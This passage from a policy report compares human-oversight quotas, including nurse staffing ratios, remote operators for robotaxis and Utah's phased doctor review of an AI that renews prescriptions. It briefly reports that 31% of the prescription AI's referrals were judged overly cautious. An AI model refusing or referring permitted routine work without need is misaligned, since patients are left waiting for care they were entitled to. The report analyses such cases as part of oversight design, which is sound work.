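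Hiding the verdict itself is harder, because anyone asked to confirm an alert knows that the system has found a match. An organisation could make the verdict less predictable by mixing the alerts with pairs of lookalikes it knows are different people. Checkers would then regularly have to reject pairs, and the organisation could count how many known false matches they approved. White and colleagues suggested a similar test in 2015, with known matches hidden in passport officers' lists.

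Choosing better checkers would help too. The examiners outperformed ordinary passport staff by 21 percentage points, while adding a second person gained three or four points in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, which used an easier task. The Act requires "competence" but sets no test for it. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) used standard tests to select the strongest of 114 students and had them check passport lists a week later. The selected students wrongly reported a match on 13.1% of the lists that contained no match, compared with 20.8% for the whole group.

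Combining several people's answers improves accuracy, and selecting the people improves it further. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaging three ordinary students' answers raised their score from 0.873 to 0.941, and averaging three selected students' answers gave 0.963. The students answered independently and the researchers combined their answers afterwards, so colleagues who can see each other's answers may gain less.

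Even careful, independent checkers will sometimes approve the same lookalike if they have only the same two photos. The second person could instead check something other than the face, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime. A lookalike has no particular reason to have been at the scene, so this check could catch mistakes that looking at the photos again would miss.

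## Staffing ratios for nurses and for robotaxi operators

It's hard to infer much about errors from the number of content moderators a company employs, but hospitals offer better evidence on staffing ratios. They record which patients die, and some governments have set minimum nurse ratios in certain hospitals but not others.

### Queensland's minimum ratios

On 1 July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse numbers for 27 public hospitals. Their general medical and surgical wards must average at least one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts, and one for every seven at night (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021, *RN4CAST Australia*).

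*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others in Queensland that treated similar patients but had no compulsory ratios. The study used the records of 231,902 patients from the year before the change and 257,253 from two years after it, and adjusted for how ill the patients were.

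In the hospitals with ratios, the odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11%. In the comparison hospitals they rose by 7%, though this could be due to chance. Readmissions within a week stayed level in the first group and rose by 6% in the second. Hospital stays shortened in both groups, but by about 5% more where the ratios applied. The researchers estimate that the policy prevented 255 readmissions and 145 deaths, or about one death for every 1,100 patients treated in the ratio hospitals. The shorter stays and avoided readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

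The government chose the 27 hospitals, so something else may have improved there at the same time. McHugh and colleagues therefore checked whether patients did better where staffing had improved more. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, 7% lower odds of readmission and 3% shorter stays.

This supports the idea that the nurses made the difference, but staffing may not explain all of the difference. An 11% fall in one group and a 7% rise in the other make a gap of about 17%. At 7% per patient, staffing would explain the whole gap only if the ratio hospitals had cut their nurses' loads by about two and a half patients more than the others did. That seems too much, because the share of all hospitals with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell only from 83% to 58%. The staffing figures are also rough, because they come from surveys that about 30%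 of nurses answered, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough answers to use. Errors in such figures tend to make the effect of staffing look smaller than it is.

Queensland Health, the department that introduced the ratios, helped pay for the study. But the data on deaths come from official records, so nurses who liked the policy could not have influenced them.

### Mixed results in California

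A 1999 California law led to a minimum of one nurse per six patients on general wards from January 2004, and one per five from January 2005. Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, compared hospitals that had fallen short of the standard with hospitals that already met it. The law gave each patient in the first group about 58 more minutes of nursing a day, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

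Heart attack patients in those hospitals went home 5% sooner and were no more likely to return within 30 days, so they had probably recovered faster rather than left too early. The law had no effect on how many died in hospital. Raja's explanation is that most such deaths happen in intensive care, where California had required one nurse per two patients since the 1970s.

Other studies found less benefit. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared the state with 12 others up to 2006. Deaths among patients with complications fell more in some California hospitals than elsewhere, but infections caused by medical care rose more in some. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (2012) found that staffing improved where it had been too low, but measured patient safety did not improve with it. These studies may have ended too early to measure the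 full effect. In Raja's data, the reduction in heart attack patients' stays grew from 2.6% in the first year to 6.9% after three years, perhaps because many of the new nurses were recently licensed and needed time to gain experience.

The most favourable estimate comes from comparing California with two other states. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) uses a 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses. On medical and surgical wards, a nurse cared for an average of 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. Capital & Main reports an estimate by Aiken's group that, with California's ratios on surgical wards, New Jersey's hospitals would have had 14% fewer deaths and Pennsylvania's 11% fewer. This is weaker evidence than the Queensland study because it compares hospitals at one point in time. Hospitals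 with more nurses may also be better run, and the researchers could adjust only for characteristics such as size, technology and teaching status.

Ratios can also make it harder for some patients to get hospital care. Raja found that the affected hospitals spent 9% more on wages per patient day and cut an average of 16 beds each, or 14%. The remaining beds were 64% full, so these hospitals probably turned few people away. But Raja's main sample includes only hospitals that stayed open throughout, so it can't show whether the law made others close. *California's Minimum Nurse-Staffing Law and its Impact on Hospital Closure* found that California's hospitals closed at 2.25 times the rate of matched hospitals in the years after the law passed, and emergency departments at 2.84 times the rate.

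Hospitals mostly obeyed the law, even though the state had no set fines for breaking it until 2020. In 2006, only seven of the 212 hospitals in Raja's sample had too few nurses on average, though others may have fallen short on particular shifts. Nursing homes have found it harder. California raised their minimum staffing in 2018 and added a separate minimum for nurse aides, but only about 70% of homes met the new requirement for aides, according to Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*

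### More time from someone who can act

A nurse with five patients has an average of 12 minutes an hour for each, while a nurse with four has 15. In the 2006 survey, 33% of California's nurses said their workload made them miss changes in patients' conditions, compared with 41% in New Jersey and 37% in Pennsylvania. Before Queensland introduced its ratios, nearly a third of nurses there said they had too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse.

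The extra time is valuable because a nurse who notices a problem can also act on it, such as by giving treatment or calling a doctor. More nurses can therefore catch a larger share of problems and make it more likely that catching one changes the outcome in time. They also provide more of the routine care that prevents problems, so a ratio for people who only watch a system would probably achieve less.

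The number of patients is also a fairly good guide to workload. Every patient needs regular attention, and those who need the most go to units with stricter ratios. Even a one-day shortage seems to matter. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covers 626,313 admissions to four English hospital groups. The risk of death rose by 8% for each of a patient's first five days on which the ward had fewer registered nurses than its own average. The study was not an experiment, so some of this increase may have other causes.

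### One operator for three cars, or for 43

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, also depend on people, who help the cars remotely from offices. China's 2023 *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* require at least one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis. Most other autonomous passenger and freight vehicles must carry a trained safety worker on board, according to the summary of the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

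Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has far fewer remote agents per car than the Chinese ratio requires. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. Under the Chinese ratio, Waymo would need 1,000.

If operators divided their time equally, each car would get 20 minutes of attention an hour under the Chinese rule and 84 seconds at Waymo. But the Chinese rule is meant for operators who monitor the cars and look for trouble themselves. Waymo's agents do not watch any particular car. When a car's software registers uncertainty, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents, and one of them answers it and then takes the next question from another car. An agent who only answers questions can serve many more cars, but will not notice a mistake if the car sends no question about it.

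In practice, the difference between the countries is smaller than the rule suggests. *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* (Wong) describes remote operators at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, who also respond when a car asks for help, for example when a police officer is turning traffic away from a closed road. They also call passengers who have not fastened their seat belts. Constant monitoring would be hard to sustain because people who watch for rare events often become less attentive over time.

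It is also unclear how strictly China has applied the ratio. Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about six vehicles per remote worker now, rising to 26 by 2035. Six is twice the Chinese limit, but the estimate may cover companies outside China, and it may count everyone employed rather than only those on duty. A post staffed around the clock needs more than four full-time employees, so six cars per employee could mean about 25 per operator on duty. By the same calculation, Waymo's 43 cars per operator on duty would be about ten per employee, a much more reassuring figure for the same service.

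### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and the truck company Aurora how their remote staff work. All seven refused to disclose how often staff step in to help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies measure the frequency differently. Waymo called its figures trade secrets. In its letter to Markey, it added that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because they often ask for advice when they could safely proceed without it, and they resolve the "vast majority" of requests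 themselves before an agent answers. Waymo also refused to disclose its ratio of operators to vehicles, although the same letter includes both numbers needed to calculate it.

Waymo's objection to raw counts is reasonable, since some requests are only for an agent to check whether the cabin is clean. But it could publish the number of driving questions that agents answer, how long the cars wait and how often the answers are wrong. Motional disclosed a little more than the others. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to 6%. This suggests its cars have improved at avoiding obstacles, but without the total number of requests, we can't tell whether they need less help overall.

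Markey also found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. Half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States.

The time a signal takes to travel between car and operator varied by company, from about 100 milliseconds one way to at least 300. Markey considers the longer delays dangerous. His objection applies more strongly to steering a car remotely than to answering its requests for guidance, which usually takes an agent several seconds anyway. All the companies said the car stays in control of its driving, except that Tesla's operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

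No federal standard covers the qualifications of remote staff or the delays, and the report calls for clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. Zoox's approach, described in its reply, is a good alternative to a fixed ratio. The company tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

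### When requests arrive faster than answers

Remote agents face the same limit that Naito describes for reviewers, and they fall behind when requests take more time than they have. The companies keep their request rates secret, so the rates in this example are invented. If 70 agents each need half a minute per request, together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each send a request every half hour, the agents receive 100 a minute. They are then busy about 71% of the time, and few cars have to wait.

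Now suppose an unusual event causes each car to send a request every 15 minutes. The agents receive 200 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take more than four minutes to reach an agent. After half an hour, the backlog is 1,800 and the wait is about 13 minutes. If requests then return to normal, the agents can answer only 40 more requests a minute than they receive, so they need another 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

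The real figures would differ, partly because a car that is already waiting usually won't send a second request, which slows the growth of the backlog. But a stopped car can block the cars behind it, which may then request help too.

A fixed ratio provides the same number of agents per car on the quiet day and the bad day, so it can protect against a surge only if it leaves enough spare capacity. China's ratio would leave enough in this example, since 1,000 operators could answer 2,000 requests a minute. On a normal day, however, they would spend only 5% of their time answering requests. That is a lot of idle staff to keep for rare emergencies, unless they also do other useful work.

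Agents could instead answer faster. At 15 seconds per request, the same 70 people could handle 280 requests a minute, but they would have half as long to look at each scene. The company could also reduce the number of requests per car or take some cars off the road.

Nurses have a more even workload than robotaxi operators. A ward's patients rarely all get worse in the same minute, but cars running the same software can all need help with the same problem at once. An average request rate, even if companies published it, would therefore be a poor guide to how many operators they need.

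### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking each other.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. On the day of the power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The outage caused a sudden rise in these requests and a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

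Waymo did not say how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, so we can't work out how many more agents it would have needed. Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Smith suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communication, or the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. He also suspected poor queue management, which he had seen elsewhere in the industry. If one car is blocking five others, an agent should help that car first, but a system that treats every car separately may not give it priority.

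The human check caused part of the trouble. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards, Waymo gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It did not announce that it would hire more agents. The change should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a check in some cases where the car may be wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often agents had corrected the cars at dark signals, which Waymo has not disclosed.

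A backlog does less harm if cars can wait somewhere safe. In September 2025, a hailstorm in Beijing stopped several of Pony.ai's robotaxis at once. Their emergency systems pulled them over to the roadside, according to Wong, and an operator spent several hours checking the cars and calling their passengers. She was extremely busy, but the cars could wait there without blocking a junction.

Crowds can also cause a surge in requests for help. During the May 2026 holiday in China, Pony.ai carried about 3,000 groups and individual passengers away from pop concerts in Guangzhou over four nights. Many had never used a robotaxi and pressed the help button to ask about luggage or changing their destination. If the same staff answer passengers and cars, a ratio based only on the number of cars won't account for this work.

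### A wrong answer about a school bus

In the United States, drivers must usually stop for a school bus while its stop sign is extended. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, examined a case in which a Waymo passed a bus that was picking up pupils. According to Markey's office, the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent.

Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject bad advice. That is more convincing for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But a car often sends a question to an agent because its software can't work out the answer. If the agent gets a fact wrong, such as whether a bus is letting children board, the car may have no basis for rejecting the answer.

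Markey asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Either could have contributed. But Waymo's connection to its overseas agents is only about a tenth of a second slower than to its American ones, while an agent needs seconds to answer. A bus could extend its stop sign during those seconds wherever the agent was.

More agents would have helped only if this agent had been rushing. Otherwise, the problem was the quality of the answer. Waymo assesses agents on correctness and speed, and supervisors review a sample of their work. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification until they retrain. It also trains agents on recordings of real events. It could use similar recordings with known answers to measure how often agents are wrong, and test them at different speeds to see how much time they need.

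Remote agents account for only part of Waymo's safety record. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, a service with only one agent per 43 cars can be much safer than human drivers. But the figure doesn't measure how many crashes the agents prevented or caused, and it leaves out traffic jams and blocked ambulances.

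### New rules in China and the United States

China is preparing a compulsory national safety standard for automated driving. Under the draft, remote staff could help driverless cars only after a collision or malfunction, or when a passenger asks, and manufacturers would have to monitor the connection between car and operator. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists no staffing ratio and describes most of the requirements as qualitative. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that the standard was going through approval in July 2026. It is unclear whether the one-to-three ratio in the trial guidelines will still apply alongside the standard.

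American regulators have been relaxing some vehicle rules and have allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). This could make remote help more important, because a police officer or firefighter can't get in and drive such a car out of the way.

After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas will require companies to have a licence and a plan for dealing with emergencies, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A useful plan would cover what happens when many cars need help at once. Smith has called for planning that includes overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications.

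Smith also wants a minimum standard for what a car does while it waits for advice. Engineers call a vehicle "level 4" if it can drive itself under certain conditions without relying on a person to take over. He argues that if a car stops in a traffic lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not stop there, it arguably belongs in level 3, the category for vehicles that still need a person as a backup. Regulators could test this by cutting a car's connection at a dark traffic light and seeing where it stops.

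## Doctors' review of AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has set in writing how many of an AI's decisions about renewing prescriptions doctors must check, whereas robotaxi companies mostly decide for themselves how many people respond to requests from their cars. Utah's review quota starts at 100% and falls in stages to between 5% and 10%.

### Three phases of review

Doctronic, a health technology company, launched its AI prescription system in Utah in January 2026. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend certain rules so that a company can test an AI product. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

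A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a prescription drug they already take. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of drugs pharmacies have dispensed, then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

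Doctors review its decisions in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In phase one, a doctor can stop a bad renewal. In phase two, doctors still see every decision, but a patient may already be taking the drug by the time a doctor objects, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review. In phase three, doctors see few renewals outside the sample unless a pharmacist or patient asks for a review.

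Doctronic has a strong financial reason to reach phase three. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A doctor who cost the company $120 an hour would use up that fee in two minutes.

### 250 patients, or 250 per drug class?

Press accounts describe a much stricter first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Dinsmore gives the same rule and adds that a random sample of about 10% would follow. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so doctors would review 2,250 prescriptions in the first phase if the reports refer to those classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

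The signed agreement is the best guide to what is in force, because it replaces any other understanding between the parties and they can change it only in writing. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health law professor Mello, also gives the figure as 250 patients. In April 2026, the state described phase two as review of prescriptions soon after they are issued, with random sampling only in phase three. The changes it proposed in May concerned the drug list, health records, monitoring of particular drugs and liability, but not the size of the phases.

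The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Either it had not reached 250 patients or the state was keeping it in phase one. The agreement counts patients rather than prescriptions, so the repeat use that Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, called "off the charts" doesn't bring phase two closer. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past October 2026.

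### What a clean first phase could rule out

If doctors check 250 renewals and find no errors, the AI's error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. If the doctors notice only 60% of errors, that limit rises to 2%. If phase two also turned up no errors, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, assuming the doctors catch every error and each patient has one renewal. Ruling out an error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals, which could still matter if it killed someone, would take about 30,000 reviews with no errors found.

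These limits apply to the average renewal, and the AI may handle some drugs much worse than others. Utah has removed one drug from the original list of 192, so 250 patients come to about 1.3 for each remaining drug. Even if patients requested every drug equally often, about 50 drugs would probably not come up at all. The real number would be higher because some drugs are far more common than others.

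The review described in the press, with 250 patients in each of the nine classes, would have been a better test. If doctors found no errors among 250 patients in a class, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%. With 250 patients in total, each class gets 28 on average, and a rate of about 10% is still possible even if doctors find no errors.

Some harm also appears only after the review. A patient who takes a drug for 90 days without an overdue blood test may become ill after the doctor has approved the renewal.

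The state has started to treat the riskier drugs differently. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, which is presumably the one that has since been taken off the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed extra questions about bleeding, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. This targeted review depends on how dangerous the drug is, so it would still apply after the general quota had fallen.

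### A shorter schedule for acne

In October 2026, Utah approved Nolla Health's AI, which writes first prescriptions instead of renewals. It assesses a patient's acne and can prescribe from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI was already prescribing for some patients that month, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

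Utah also has an agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's comparison of Legion and Doctronic. The table shows the three schedules. The error limits assume perfect reviewers and one decision per patient.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Writes first prescriptions for acne |
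| Doctor approves in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Highest likely error rate after a clean first phase | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Highest likely error rate after two clean phases | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.6% |

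One argument for Nolla's smaller numbers is that its short drug list means more patients per drug, and a badly chosen acne cream will usually do less harm than a badly chosen blood thinner. But with a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Nolla's AI can get the diagnosis wrong, and a hundred patients may include very few with a rash that only looks like acne. Nolla's weekly sample improves on Doctronic's monthly one because doctors could notice a new fault sooner.

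### Moving on without a pass mark

The Doctronic agreement lists three measures for phase one: the share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no required level for any of them. As written, phase two starts with the 251st patient, however often doctors have agreed with the AI.

The state has more control than this suggests, because it can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. It also wrote in April 2026 that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but gave no figure for what counts as consistent.

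Utah did set minimum rates at which doctors must agree with Legion's AI: more than 98% for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first phase. At the 91% agreement rate in Doctronic's early results, 250 recommended renewals would produce about 22 disagreements. The systems handle different drugs, so a different minimum for Doctronic might be reasonable, but Utah could still set it before seeing the results.

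This kind of pass mark has its own weaknesses. An AI whose true agreement rate is 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test by luck. More seriously, doctors can help the AI pass by approving whatever it recommends.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

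At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals and 280 referrals. Doctors would approve about 655 of the renewals and question 65, and about 87 of the referrals would be unnecessary.

The doctors questioned 9% of renewals, which is mildly encouraging about them as well as the AI. Reviewers who signed everything, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, would have questioned none. But the 9% isn't the doctors' detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 655 approved renewals they should also have questioned.

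Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. With 180 recommended renewals (72% of 250), an observed rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%.

None of the known disagreements seems to have been serious. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, in a status report about three months after the launch, listed ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

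Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since many referrals were overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily. But an AI that needs less evidence to renew will probably also approve more cases it should have referred. The review of the first 250 patients would then have tested a more cautious system than the one in use. Mello raises a similar concern about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

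### How 91% became 97%

When a doctor questioned a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare. The second doctor therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

This procedure can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second doctor saw only the 9% of renewals that a colleague had questioned. Agreement rose whenever the second doctor approved one and otherwise stayed the same. No second doctor looked at the 91% that the first had approved, so nobody could catch a renewal there that should have been stopped. If the second doctors had decided by tossing a coin, agreement would still have risen from 91% to about 95.5%.

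Suppose instead that two doctors had judged every renewal separately. If each had questioned 9%, and both had questioned the same 3%, at least one of them would have questioned 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, and both would have approved 85%. The same judgements can therefore give an agreement rate of 91% if one particular doctor has to approve, 97% if either can, or 85% if both must. The 3% comes from the published results, but the 9% for the second doctors is a guess.

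Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this problem discrepant analysis. Breast screening mostly avoids it because either reader can send a scan to arbitration, whereas in Utah only the first doctor could start a dispute.

Rereading disputed cases still helps doctors decide what to do about each patient, and the second doctor may often have been right that the extra information was unnecessary. But to measure how well the AI does, a second doctor also needs to read a random sample of the approved renewals without knowing that a colleague approved them.

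The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Rereading only the disputed renewals can't establish this, though it would be a good result because doctors often differ over the same patient. The two doctors agreed with each other on only about a third of the disputed renewals, which doesn't show how often they would agree on ordinary ones.

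The choice between 91% and 97% matters for phase three, when doctors would review a random 5–10% sample of renewals. If 3% of recommended renewals need more information, 10,000 renewals would include 300 such cases, and the sample would contain about 15 to 30 of them. If the first doctors were right about the 9%, there would be 900 cases, with about 45 to 90 in the sample. Most would probably do little harm, judging by the state's risk ratings, but 90–95% of them would no longer be seen by a doctor unless someone asked for a review.

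### What the reviewers can't see

The reviewing doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed something important, the doctor may not have known it either, and the two could agree on a bad renewal.

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or hospital notes. In its memorandum, the state gives the example of a clinician who stops a drug or changes the dose at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing record. The AI could renew that prescription, and a doctor with the same record could approve the renewal. A patient might mention this, but people don't always remember or understand what a hospital has changed.

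Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug to a renewal, though that doctor might still notice. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves it to patients to tell that doctor, but sends the refill data to Surescripts, where other doctors' record systems can find it.

The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or offer a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. The state decided against this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and these adults may need the service most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note the reason when a patient refuses.

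The state also pointed out that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with limited review of each one, and Utah pharmacists can supply some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. This is a fair objection to comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. But the state acknowledges that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot treats. A trial that compared the AI's renewals with ordinary ones and followed both groups of patients would show whether the AI does better or worse than current practice.

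### Doctronic's own doctors

The doctors who produced these results work with Doctronic, so the company has been evaluating its own product. They may be honest, but they know that frequent disagreement with the AI could delay the phase in which it works mostly alone. In American radiology, reviewers seem to report fewer errors than they notice, even when their only reason to hold back is reluctance to criticise a colleague.

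Utah also weakened one reason for these doctors to be careful by agreeing not to take licensing action against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled. Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In May the state proposed deleting that clause. The Utah Office of AI Policy's agreement for Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bans such disclaimers from the start and provides for state-vetted auditors.

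Utah has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, but Fierce Healthcare mentions no results from it in its account of the pilot's first seven months. If auditors only check that Doctronic counted its doctors' answers correctly, they can confirm the 91% figure but not whether those answers were right. They would learn more if outside doctors judged a random sample of cases, including approved ones, using fuller health records.

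### The licensing board's demand

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the state on regulating doctors, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works, and so is not routine paperwork. They warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

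The state refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already as safe as ordinary care because a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

The answer is a reasonable defence of phase one, since a doctor could still stop each renewal. It barely applies to phases two and three, when the AI's decisions would take effect before a doctor saw them, if a doctor saw them at all. The board's objection also partly applies to phase one, because a doctor who reads the AI's notes is not reassessing the patient in person.

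In a letter to the board in June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and asked for independent validation before doctors review less. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that the later phases would make human review only occasional.

The state has set up a joint working group with the board and invited it to examine the pilot's data. It has also asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots, so board members may be able to question the next system's review phases before patients start using it.

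## Review quotas that could work for AI decisions

Numerical oversight rules fix very different things, and most of them leave open whether reviewers catch errors.

| Case | What the number fixes | What it leaves open | What the evidence shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cigna's insurance denials | A doctor signs every denial | How long the doctor spends on each | Over 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each (Cigna disputes this average) |
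| US Pap smears | Second reading of at least 10% of negative slides; at most 100 slides a day per reader | How many abnormal slides the second reader notices | Second readers missed 73% of abnormal slides in one trial |
| English breast screening | Two readers for every mammogram | Whether the second reader sees the first opinion | 10% more cancers and 22% fewer recalls than with the first reader alone |
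| California ballots | Hand count of 1% of precincts | The chance of catching a wrong winner | If 5% of precincts have a miscount, a 19% chance of finding one in a county with 400 precincts and 87% in one with 4,000 |
| Indonesian village roads | An audit of every project instead of 4% | Whether auditors can prove theft | Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points |
| Facebook moderation in the EU | Nothing, but Meta must publish headcounts | How many posts each moderator reviews | No clear link between reviewers per user and reversed removals |
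| EU face recognition matches | Two people confirm each match | Whether they see each other's answers | Averaging two people's answers raised accuracy by three or four points in experiments |
| Queensland hospital wards | One nurse for every four patients by day | How nurses use the extra time | Odds of death fell by 11% and rose by 7% in comparison hospitals |
| Chinese robotaxis | One remote operator for every three cars | How fast help arrives when many cars need it | Effect on errors unknown |
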